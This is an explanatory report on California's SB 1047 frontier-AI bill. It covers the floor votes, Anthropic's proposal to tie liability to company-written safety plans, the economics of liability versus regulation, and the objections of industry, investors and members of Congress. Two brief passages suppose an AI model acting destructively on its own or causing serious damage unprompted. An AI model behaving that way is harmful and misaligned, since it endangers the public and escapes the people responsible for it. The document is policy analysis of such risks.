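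Elon Musk endorsed the bill on August 26 in a post on X. He said the decision was difficult and would upset some people, but that he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years, just as governments regulate any technology that may endanger the public. Critics had doubted his motives for supporting the pause letter, but this bill would also have applied to his own company, xAI, and he did not ask for an exemption. Grok-3, which xAI released less than six months later, would probably have been among the first covered models. Musk may still have expected the rules to burden OpenAI more.

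### The votes

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a copy of the official bill history, gives the three floor votes:

| Chamber | Date in 2024 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | May 21 | 32 | 1 |
| Assembly, amended bill | August 28 | 48 | 16 |
| Senate, agreement to the Assembly's changes | August 29 | 30 | 9 |

Wiener's press releases gave different figures for the last two votes, 49–15 and 29–9. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) confirms 48–16 and records no vote changes on the bill, so 49–15 was probably an early count or a mistake.

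The journal lists members by name without their parties. Sorting the names by party shows that Assembly Democrats voted 46 to 7 for the bill, while nine did not vote, two of them because they were ill. The Democrats who opposed it included Jacqui Irwin and Evan Low, whose district was in Silicon Valley. Only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill, while nine voted against it and six did not vote.

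Opposition to the bill grew even as amendments reduced what it required of developers. Three Senate committees approved it in the spring without a single vote against. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1 in July, and the Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3 in August. In the full Senate, the number of opponents rose from one in May to nine in the second vote, on the amended bill. The August concessions may still have kept some votes that Wiener would otherwise have lost. The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on September 9, the same day as the employees' letter.

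## Anthropic's proposal: company-written plans and liability after harm

Anthropic requested several of the August amendments to SB 1047, but it had wanted a different kind of law. Wiener wanted the state to be able to act against a developer with inadequate precautions even if nobody had been harmed, an approach known as *pre-harm enforcement*. Anthropic wanted developers to choose their own precautions and be held liable if those precautions failed. It called this *deterrence*, because the threat of a ruinous lawsuit is supposed to make a company careful.

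### The letter of July 23, 2024

Anthropic (2024) explained the idea in a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, the Democratic chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if legislators made all the changes it listed, but did not commit either way if they made only some.

Anthropic agreed with Wiener about the danger. It thought models would very likely soon be able to cause catastrophic harm, either through human misuse or by acting destructively on their own. It did not believe that companies had adequate incentives to manage these risks.

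Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent such harm. Less than a year earlier, it had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for testing each generation of models and adding safeguards as they become more dangerous. Anthropic described such plans as "wet clay." Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had worked on the policy for months and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company feared that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would be wrong about what works and have the power to impose its mistakes on everyone.

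Under Anthropic's alternative:

- Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents.
- The state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
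- After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a defect in it had materially contributed, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had carried out the attack.

Anthropic compared its models with laptops to explain when a toolmaker should answer for a criminal's use of the tool. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought it had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The difference from a laptop maker is clearest when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can then also cut off a suspicious customer. The developer of an open-weight model has less control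 after release, though it decides whether to publish the weights.

Anthropic expected the plan to appeal to people who doubted the danger, because they could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril." This is also a weakness, because deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at zero has no reason to change its behavior, however large the possible damages, even though the public would also be harmed if it were wrong.

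### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether the state or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Anthropic's case rested mainly on the first, and developers did know much more about their models than California officials did. But the possibility that a developer could not pay, or would never face a successful lawsuit, favors rules.

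Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when a company cannot pay. Suppose that precautions cost x and that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the company takes more of them. If an accident would cause a loss of L, society does best when the company minimizes

x + p(x) × L

But a company with assets of A, smaller than L, can lose only A. If it is liable for every accident it causes and cares only about its average return, it minimizes

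x + p(x) × A

It therefore takes too few precautions. Higher damages make no difference, because the company could not pay the original amount.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong applied this problem to AI in a discussion of the post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*. The commenter imagined a developer worth $5 billion whose model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. A safeguard that cut the chance of that catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent would be worth $4 billion to society (1 percent of $400 billion) but only $50 million to the developer (1 percent of $5 billion).

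Anthropic proposed a negligence rule, under which a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell found that this gives companies a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so removes their liability. If a court would accept the safeguard in the example as reasonable care, installing it removes the developer's entire 2 percent chance of losing $5 billion, an expected saving of $100 million. The developer would still refuse a $500 million safeguard, although society would gain eight times that amount. The stronger incentive also assumes that the developer knows what a court will count as reasonable care, and Anthropic's main argument was that nobody had established this yet.

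Causation could also be hard to prove. Injured people would have to show that the model gave the attacker real help and that a defect in the developer's protocol contributed to the harm. The attacker might also have used textbooks, other models and skilled accomplices, and someone who ran an open-weight model privately might leave no record of its answers. Detailed test records would help a court establish what the developer knew, but Anthropic asked legislators to relax the requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce the tests.

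Damages also cannot restore lives, and nobody would be left to sue after the extinction that Amodei and others had warned about in 2023. Short of extinction, the LessWrong commenter thought that several catastrophes of around $1 billion, well before a much larger one, might teach developers to be careful while they could still pay. Developers would learn this too late if the much larger catastrophe came first.

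Insurance is the usual remedy for a company that can't pay, and another commenter suggested requiring a very large policy. It would have to be compulsory. Shavell showed that companies with too few assets have little reason to buy full coverage, because part of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear themselves. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them when insurers cannot. In 2024, an insurer would have had to rely on the same immature tests as a regulator, and it might have gone bankrupt in a $400 billion catastrophe. Neither Anthropic's letter nor the bill required insurance.

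Audits could help with the problem of observation, because an outside auditor can tell insurers and courts whether a developer is following its plan. But a mandatory audit happens before any harm, so it restores some of the oversight Anthropic wanted to avoid. The California Legislature also included a narrower safeguard in the final bill, which let a court hold related companies all responsible if they had deliberately arranged their structure to avoid liability and so put damages or penalties out of reach. That would stop a rich parent company from using a poor subsidiary to avoid paying, but it would not help if the whole group had too little money.

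In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that liability and regulation work best together, because regulators lack the information to set perfect rules and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. For frontier AI, this supports combining liability with some safety duties that the state can enforce before harm occurs. Anthropic's July proposal had few of these, because a developer could satisfy most of it by writing a weak plan, following it and describing it honestly. The developer could also revise the plan later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitments in February 2026. Still, the economics does not show how detailed the state's rules should be, and Anthropic had good reason to doubt that officials could write detailed ones well in 2024.

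### Which requests legislators adopted

Wiener acknowledged that the August amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic," according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The final text compares with the main requests as follows:

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to failures to publish or follow a plan, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: fines for unsafe development only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions available for any violation |
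| Count the plan's quality in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Leave the plan's contents to the company | Not adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over some of its work |
| Drop the requirement for uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Adopted |
| Stop requiring developers to specify all their tests before training | Adopted: developers record specific tests before release |
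| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million and a compute threshold |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not adopted: 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to false statements or breaches of the plan | Mostly rejected |
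| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not adopted |

The final bill may have been more lenient than Anthropic's proposal toward developers that published no plan. Anthropic would have let the state take enforcement action against them, while the bill would normally have allowed only a court order.

The court orders would also have had limits. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sponsor's lobbying arm, noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary." A court might therefore not have stopped a release over a skipped test without evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

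### Amodei's letter of August 21

Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom two days after the amended text appeared and one day before the final changes. Anthropic (2024) judged the new version to be about halfway between the original bill and the company's own proposal, and said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs." Amodei added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

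He saw the greatest benefit in making every large developer publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it. Some companies had no plan, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped companies from misleading the public about their test results. He also expected that tying liability to the quality of a company's plan would encourage companies to invest in safety research. He thought companies like his could probably manage the cost of complying.

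Amodei was still concerned about the audits. Auditors would have to judge whether companies had met even the broad duty of reasonable care, and he worried that a badly run audit system would draw attention away from the main safety measures. He also thought the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm left room for overreach. His remaining complaints were about the cloud companies' customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and whistleblower protections that he considered open to abuse.

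Amodei estimated that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time. He also thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had better-established practices. On those estimates, serious misuse could become possible before detailed rules made sense. Amodei recognized this dilemma and recommended adaptable regulation in the meantime, including outside auditors, private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, and insurance rules. These measures would give outsiders a larger role than the July proposal had.

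### Criticism from safety advocates

The LessWrong post had objected in July that Anthropic's changes would remove the bill's main mechanism for preventing catastrophes, the state's ability to sue over a grossly inadequate testing plan. Its author also asked who would judge a plan's quality after a disaster, noting that courts might be harder for the industry to capture than a new agency but that judges would not be experts in AI. The author was surprised that Anthropic would let a company forbid employees to tell the attorney general about a model they reasonably considered dangerous.

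One commenter argued that if extremely powerful AI was two or three years away, the government had to start building its expertise immediately, because a new agency would need years to become useful. This is a strong objection to abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and it holds even if the state does not yet know which tests to require. Legislators could have kept the specialists and postponed their power to set standards.

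After the August amendments, Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, complained that changes Anthropic recommended had loosened developers' legal liability. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the compromises weakened the bill's protections somewhat, but he still supported it as "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get." He thought the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency, which the amendments had left mostly intact. Outsiders could examine a company's plan and tests and press it to improve them before anything went wrong.

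Anthropic never clearly endorsed SB 1047, but it did endorse a later California bill, SB 53. Anthropic (2025) announced its support that September in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, citing the lessons of the earlier bill. The law took effect in January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish their safety frameworks and have 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. The attorney general enforces these duties through civil penalties, but the law does not include Anthropic's 2024 proposal to tie a company's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its plan.

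## Why OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture investors opposed SB 1047

The companies and investors who opposed SB 1047 made different arguments in their letters. OpenAI accepted that government should regulate frontier models but wanted the federal government to do it. Meta objected that nobody had yet developed the tests the bill required. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate the models themselves. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wrote before the August amendments, while OpenAI wrote two days after the amended text appeared.

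### OpenAI and federal authority

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on August 21, the same day Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Kwon supported the goal of developing frontier models safely (OpenAI, 2024). He mainly objected that biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, which he wanted to leave to federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the AI Safety Institute. He gave the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models as examples of California taking on federal work.

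He also feared that states would compete with Washington for a small number of experts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies. He wrote that states could still legislate on hiring bias and deepfakes, and help build data centers and power plants.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, which was nearly right. Kwon named several provisions but objected only to a state enforcing them. He did not argue that testing, audits or incident reports were harmful or impossible.

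His point about expertise was a good one, because judging whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon may take classified knowledge, which a state attorney general's office does not have. But the bill's final text already relied on federal experts by requiring the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with those of NIST and the AI Safety Institute. It also exempted products and services where the bill's duties would strictly conflict with a developer's federal contract.

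The federal alternatives Kwon listed were much weaker than the bill. He cited Biden's executive order, the voluntary commitments and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had endorsed. None of them required a company to test a model before release. He also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on" to the executive order, which he described as including the commitments. The companies had in fact made those commitments separately, three months before the order.

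Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, the former OpenAI employees who supported the bill, answered that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a real bill was close to passing. They did not think the country could wait for Congress. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position. The company had a partial defense, since the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have been federal, but Kwon weakened it by not naming a federal bill with mandatory tests among those OpenAI supported.

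### Missing standards and other people's misuse

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, accused Wiener in a letter of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill proposed, and that industry and governments were still deciding which ones to use.

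The July 3 version of the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gave opponents good grounds to object. It required developers to identify, before training, the specific tests and results that would be enough to show that a model was safe, and nobody could do that reliably in 2024. In August, legislators changed the bill to require developers to take reasonable care in planning a testing procedure, and to record the specific tests before release.

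There were still no standards after the change, but a developer no longer had to say in advance what result would count as passing. Meta had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test new models for much the same dangers, so it could evidently run tests of some kind. Under the bill, however, a court might decide whether those tests had been good enough.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment," Local News Matters reported. Google also belonged to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which objected, along with other trade groups, that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

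Opponents explained this last objection with analogies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that manufacturers would stop making useful motors if the law made them liable for bombs. The trade groups made a similar comparison with an engine.

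These analogies fit models with published weights better than models whose weights are kept private. A motor cannot refuse to serve a criminal, and neither can the laptop in Anthropic's July letter. A developer can train a model to refuse, but users can remove the refusals if the weights are published.

The bill would also have done less than the analogies suggested. Under both versions, an attack by a stranger would not have been enough to make a developer liable. The attorney general would also have had to show that the developer had violated one of its duties. The August version counted only harms that the developer's own work on the model, or its release of the model, had caused or materially enabled.

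Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, although its president, Brad Smith, had proposed licensing for the most capable models a year earlier. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) counts Microsoft, Meta and Google among the bill's opponents and notes that all three had said little about its whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on them. The protections would have been hard to attack in public that summer, soon after OpenAI employees had complained about agreements that kept them quiet.

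### The case for open models

Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published the weights of its best models. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, argued in June 2024 that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would end open releases and hurt academic research and startups.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, agreed with much of this in a Fortune article on August 6. She wrote that developers cannot predict every use of a model, and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that someone might shut down. She had recently co-founded World Labs, a startup funded by Andreessen Horowitz, though many academics with no such connection shared her concerns.

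Wiener had narrowed the bill's shutdown requirement in June, so her fear of shutdowns applied more to earlier versions than to the one then before the Assembly.

Two days later, three organizations that depend on open software took a friendlier approach. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) thanked Wiener's staff for listening, praised his proposed public computing cluster, and described themselves as "strong proponents of effective AI regulation." Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains open models, and Hugging Face hosts such models for download. They thought the bill's basic structure needed significant changes but did not ask legislators to abandon it.

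They had four main requests, and the August amendments addressed most of them. They wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance," and legislators replaced the term with "reasonable care." They doubted that anyone could identify tests proving that every modified copy would be safe, and the final text required a careful testing procedure instead. They wanted limits on the Frontier Model Division's power to change the compute thresholds, and the agency that took over this job had to consider a list of factors and consult the open-source community. They also found the bill's definition of an open-source model too narrow, and legislators deleted it.

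On August 30, Mozilla (2024) still warned of "the serious harms that this bill may do to the open-source ecosystem." The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had founded to promote open AI, said its concerns from May remained.

The main remaining dispute was over derivatives, because the duty to plan for other people's changes to a model was still heaviest for developers that published their weights. No amendment could have removed this difference without undermining the bill's purpose. If users can easily remove a model's safeguards, a test that ignores this will underestimate the danger. Whether the heavier duty was justified depends on how dangerous the models were and how much good the open ones did.

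### Regulating uses instead of models

Andreessen Horowitz had more than $35 billion in committed capital and held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that any regulation should aim to reduce bad outcomes instead of restricting innovation. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to use weapons of mass destruction, develop biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. Ramaswamy thought more rules aimed at the technology would add little.

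He also argued that American software had flourished because regulators normally left companies free to research and publish until a product reached consumers. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, even on a developer that never sold its model.

Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, similarly argued in June that responsibility for misuse belongs to the people who abuse a tool. More than 130 startup founders signed its letter, which warned that "vague language" in the bill could "kill California tech," according to Local News Matters. Ng thought the bill's fundamental mistake was regulating a general-purpose technology instead of its applications.

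This is close to the "precision regulation" that IBM had recommended to senators in 2023, and it has the same weakness against people who ignore the law. Existing criminal law can punish an attacker if the police catch him alive, but it does not require the developer to check beforehand whether its model would help him. It is even less useful if a model does serious damage without being asked to, because there is no user to punish.

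Governments regulate some things before anyone misuses them, including dangerous pathogens and aircraft. The investors' argument therefore depends on frontier models being more like motors than like pathogens. That was reasonable to believe about the models on sale in August 2024, but the bill's supporters were mostly worried about later ones.

### The August 2 letter and the text of the bill

Wiener had accused the firm in a letter of spreading inaccurate claims about the bill, and Ramaswamy replied with detailed legal objections to the July 3 text. Some were accurate, and within three weeks legislators removed several of the provisions he had complained about.

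| Objection | Did the July 3 text support it? | Did the August amendments remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The thresholds would catch startups | Partly | Mostly |
| Executives could face prosecution for perjury | Yes, but only for knowing falsehoods | Yes |
| The bill created new civil liability | Yes | Partly |
| Important terms were vague | Yes for "reasonable assurance" | Partly |
| Developers had to be able to shut down models they did not control | Only on a literal reading | Yes |
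| The bill favored closed models over open ones | Partly | Partly |
| The bill interfered with interstate commerce | Arguably: nothing tied it to business in California | No |

Wiener had said the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy correctly replied that this was not true of fine-tuned models. Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer once it used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost. Based on Heim and Koessler's figures for the A100 chip, that much computation takes about 67 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $10 million at any price above 15 cents an hour. The $10 million minimum added in August would therefore have changed little at 2024 prices, but it would have protected smaller firms as computing became cheaper.

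He was less accurate about the rest. He wrote that even early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but his evidence was how much some of them had raised from investors, whereas the bill counted the computing cost of a single model. He also listed three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. Their makers had trained all three from scratch, so the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied, and none of them reached it.

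Ramaswamy thought anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill's July text put the duties on developers, which it defined as those who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A startup that made small changes to Llama would not have counted as a developer, even if Llama had been a covered model.

His longer-term worry was that growing computing power would bring ordinary companies under the law. He compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. But those controls were based only on speed, while SB 1047 also set a minimum cost for newly trained models, so cheaper computing would have taken companies out of the law. The comparison fit the July rule on fine-tuning, which had no minimum cost until August.

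The July text required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and to describe the critical harms the model might cause. Ramaswamy conceded that perjury requires willful conduct, but he feared that an executive could face charges for leaving out a severe but unlikely outcome. An honest mistake about a risk is not perjury in California, where the speaker must know that the statement is false, but most executives would still be reluctant to swear to a forecast.

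He also expected lawyers to advise companies to list every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates less useful. He cited research on financial disclosures suggesting that analysts make worse decisions when companies disclose too much. The August amendments removed the perjury clause but kept the duty to assess possible harms, so companies would still have had some reason to write long, defensive lists.

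Wiener had argued that developers already faced civil liability under existing law. Ramaswamy replied that this liability is limited, because software companies have contracts with their users and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. This is correct but has little to do with critical harms, because someone killed in a biological attack probably had no contract with the developer, and death is not a purely financial loss.

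His claim that the bill created new duties and new penalties was better supported. The July text allowed fines before any harm occurred, and the August amendments limited such fines to imminent threats.

On two points, however, the final text was stricter than the version Ramaswamy had attacked. Under the July version, a court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. In August, legislators removed that condition and the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, leaving courts to apply the ordinary rules for injunctions. They also moved the first compulsory outside audit from 2028 to 2026. Ramaswamy had objected to audits because no standard measures of AI safety existed, and the new date gave the industry two fewer years to develop them.

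He had also warned that competitors could obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The final text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law but had no such exemption for the annual compliance statements.

Ramaswamy criticized the bill as vague. He had good reason to ask what "reasonable assurance" meant, because the July text said only that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The change to "reasonable care" gave courts a familiar standard, but developers would still have had to guess which risks a court would find unreasonable. Ramaswamy also complained that the definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include ordinary tools, but this mattered little because the duties applied only to models above the thresholds.

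Wiener had said that the shutdown requirement covered only models within a developer's control. The July definition applied that condition to derivatives but not to "a covered model," so Ramaswamy's reading was literally correct. The omission made little practical difference because unmodified copies counted as derivatives. Legislators added the missing words in August.

Ramaswamy raised two further objections to what he called the "kill switch." He claimed that every model would need one, because a developer could not know before training whether the bill would apply. But a company usually knows before training whether it will spend $100 million on computation. He also feared that hackers could use the switch. That is a danger if a developer builds a remote control into the model, but the bill did not require one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down by turning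 off the servers.

Ramaswamy objected to a proposed advisory committee on open-source AI because he thought its guidelines could only add to developers' burdens. But its evaluation guidelines were for models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm, and the committee would also have advised on tax credits for smaller models. He was right that the July text gave open models few specific protections. Legislators removed the committee but kept the duty to plan for derivative models.

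**Interstate commerce.** The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long held that a state may not burden that trade too heavily. Under the test Ramaswamy cited, a court weighs the burden against the benefits to the state. He considered SB 1047's burden tremendous and its benefits "essentially nil," a conclusion that follows only if one shares his view of the danger.

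He also noted that the bill could cover developers who did no business in California and dealt with no one there. The final text did not fix this. In a 2023 case he cited, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, including those raised in other states. SB 1047 might have been easier to challenge than that law, which concerned sales in California.

But Ramaswamy also argued that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so developers could escape the bill by leaving California. If so, the bill would have burdened other states much less than he claimed. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide the question.

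### The trade associations

Trade associations had opposed the bill since the spring. On May 8, a coalition wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee to object that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training (SIIA, *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose*, 2024). The July text no longer contained that requirement. The National Venture Capital Association warned the Assembly of "severe unintended consequences" in its August 6 letter (NVCA, *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition*, 2024).

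Opponents still objected after the bill was amended. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* called for a veto if the bill passed as drafted. NetChoice, a technology trade group, and its co-signers described the harms as theoretical and the damage to California's economy as "all too real" in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organizations made the fullest criticism of the final text in a September 6 letter to Newsom. They said that the amendments had dealt with matters "at the edges of the bill," such as perjury, and that the main fault was regulating the technology itself. Much of their letter described a stricter bill than the one that had passed. They accused legislators of demanding guarantees and making developers "automatically liable" for harm, although the final text required reasonable care.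 They also complained that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, although the bill said "train."

They correctly claimed that the definition of critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but omitted that a campaign would have counted only if it led to mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or comparably grave harm.

They argued more convincingly that thresholds based on size and cost would cover some expensive models that are harmless and miss cheap ones that are dangerous. Because no agency could lower the $100 million minimum, the law would probably have missed more dangerous models as developers learned to do more with less computing power. The groups said they could support a different state bill the following year, perhaps one based on the federal AI Safety Institute's new standards.

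## Why California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill and Newsom vetoed it

SB 1047's best-known Democratic opponents were members of Congress from California, who had no vote on the bill and seldom comment on state legislation. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which handles AI legislation. She wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, that she had not expected the bill to move quickly. Wiener (2024) replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that he had published an outline almost a year before and that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

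### Lofgren's letter

Lofgren (2024) wanted government to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but thought SB 1047 would do this badly because the science was too young. Nobody had developed standard tests that developers could rely on to tell whether a model could cause a critical harm, so companies would be liable under standards that did not exist yet.

She also thought Wiener's bill focused on the wrong harms. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models lead to mass casualties, and ample evidence that AI systems discriminate and spread misinformation. Her two arguments are in tension, because if nobody can test reliably for a dangerous capability, the lack of evidence that models have it is less reassuring.

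Her third concern was open-weight models, which small companies use because they can't afford to train their own. She expected large developers to stop publishing weights if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse. She cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to leave such models unrestricted for now and watch for new risks. The report supports her case against limits on release, but watching for risks requires information, and SB 1047 would have made the largest developers report safety incidents to the state.

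Lofgren predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time." Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement covered only models in the developer's possession. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found the bill's wording ambiguous on this point, and legislators clarified it later in August. Lofgren's prediction was doubtful in any case, because thousands of companies were already building products on models that OpenAI and others ran on their own servers and could withdraw.

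She asked legislators to put the bill aside for further study, although she supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

### The letter of August 15 and Encode's reply

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill, before the Assembly had voted on it. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in the bill and repeated most of Lofgren's arguments.

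The members of Congress also objected on privacy grounds. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes them as saying that developers could hardly certify certain outcomes without undermining their users' rights. Monitoring customers to prevent misuse does reduce their privacy, but a developer can test a model before release without reading anyone's conversations.

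The eight members wrote their letter before an Assembly committee amended the bill later that day. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied the following week, and some of his answers depend on the amendments.

**Federal guidance.** Lofgren had written that the bill required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist, and the eight members made a similar claim. Gandhi objected in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require compliance and that NIST had released guidance in July. He was right about compliance, at least under the final text, which required developers to consider such guidance but not to follow it. He overstated the other point, since NIST's document on the misuse of powerful models was only a draft, as Wiener had already acknowledged. Once finished, the guidance would still have carried some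 legal weight, because a developer that ignored it might have struggled to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

Gandhi answered the objection that safety tests were immature by arguing that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. He wrote that the bill asked only for "reasonable care" and that leading companies had already promised the White House they would run such tests. The eight members had been criticizing the stricter "reasonable assurance" standard, so his reply defends the amended bill better than the version they had read.

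**Present harms.** Gandhi agreed that the bill did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation and said the country needed laws on both present and future harms. Wiener had explained to Lofgren that Congress often combines many proposals in one package, whereas California's legislature considers them one by one. About 30 AI bills were still pending in California in August. This largely answers the charge that present harms were being neglected, but it doesn't settle how likely the catastrophes were.

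Gandhi pointed out that responsibility for a model would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it. Legislators had only just added that threshold, and it would not have reassured Meta much, because most people who modify an open-weight model spend far less, leaving the original developer responsible.

The eight members warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Gandhi answered that a company could avoid the law only by giving up all its business in the state. This addresses the threat to move but not the threat to withhold models. Lofgren's example of withholding was Meta, which had kept its advanced multimodal models out of Europe while continuing to do business there.

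### Lofgren and Eshoo on the amended bill

Four days after the joint letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, that they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" in the new version and welcomed its new public reporting requirements, which they thought would show more about frontier models and their true risks. They also supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, though they did not know who would pay for CalCompute.

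Their main suggestion on weapons was federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. This is a sensible addition to testing, because an attacker with good instructions still needs materials and equipment. It does not help against cyberattacks, which may require only a computer.

They also doubted that a state could keep an open-weight model out, because a developer could publish one elsewhere and Californians could download it. They worried that a law covering only a few large firms would let those firms influence the regulator, and suggested finding ways for small firms to "safely comply with the same requirements." Taken literally, that would extend the law to the startups that other opponents wanted to protect.

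Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption. They thought AI was different, because the national interest was greater and only the federal government could negotiate international rules. Gandhi replied that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed a better one, but had so far been unable to act. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, the House Science Committee had recently advanced nine AI bills when Newsom vetoed the bill, but no congressional committee had passed anything of SB 1047's scope. Deferring to Congress therefore meant having no testing law for the time being.

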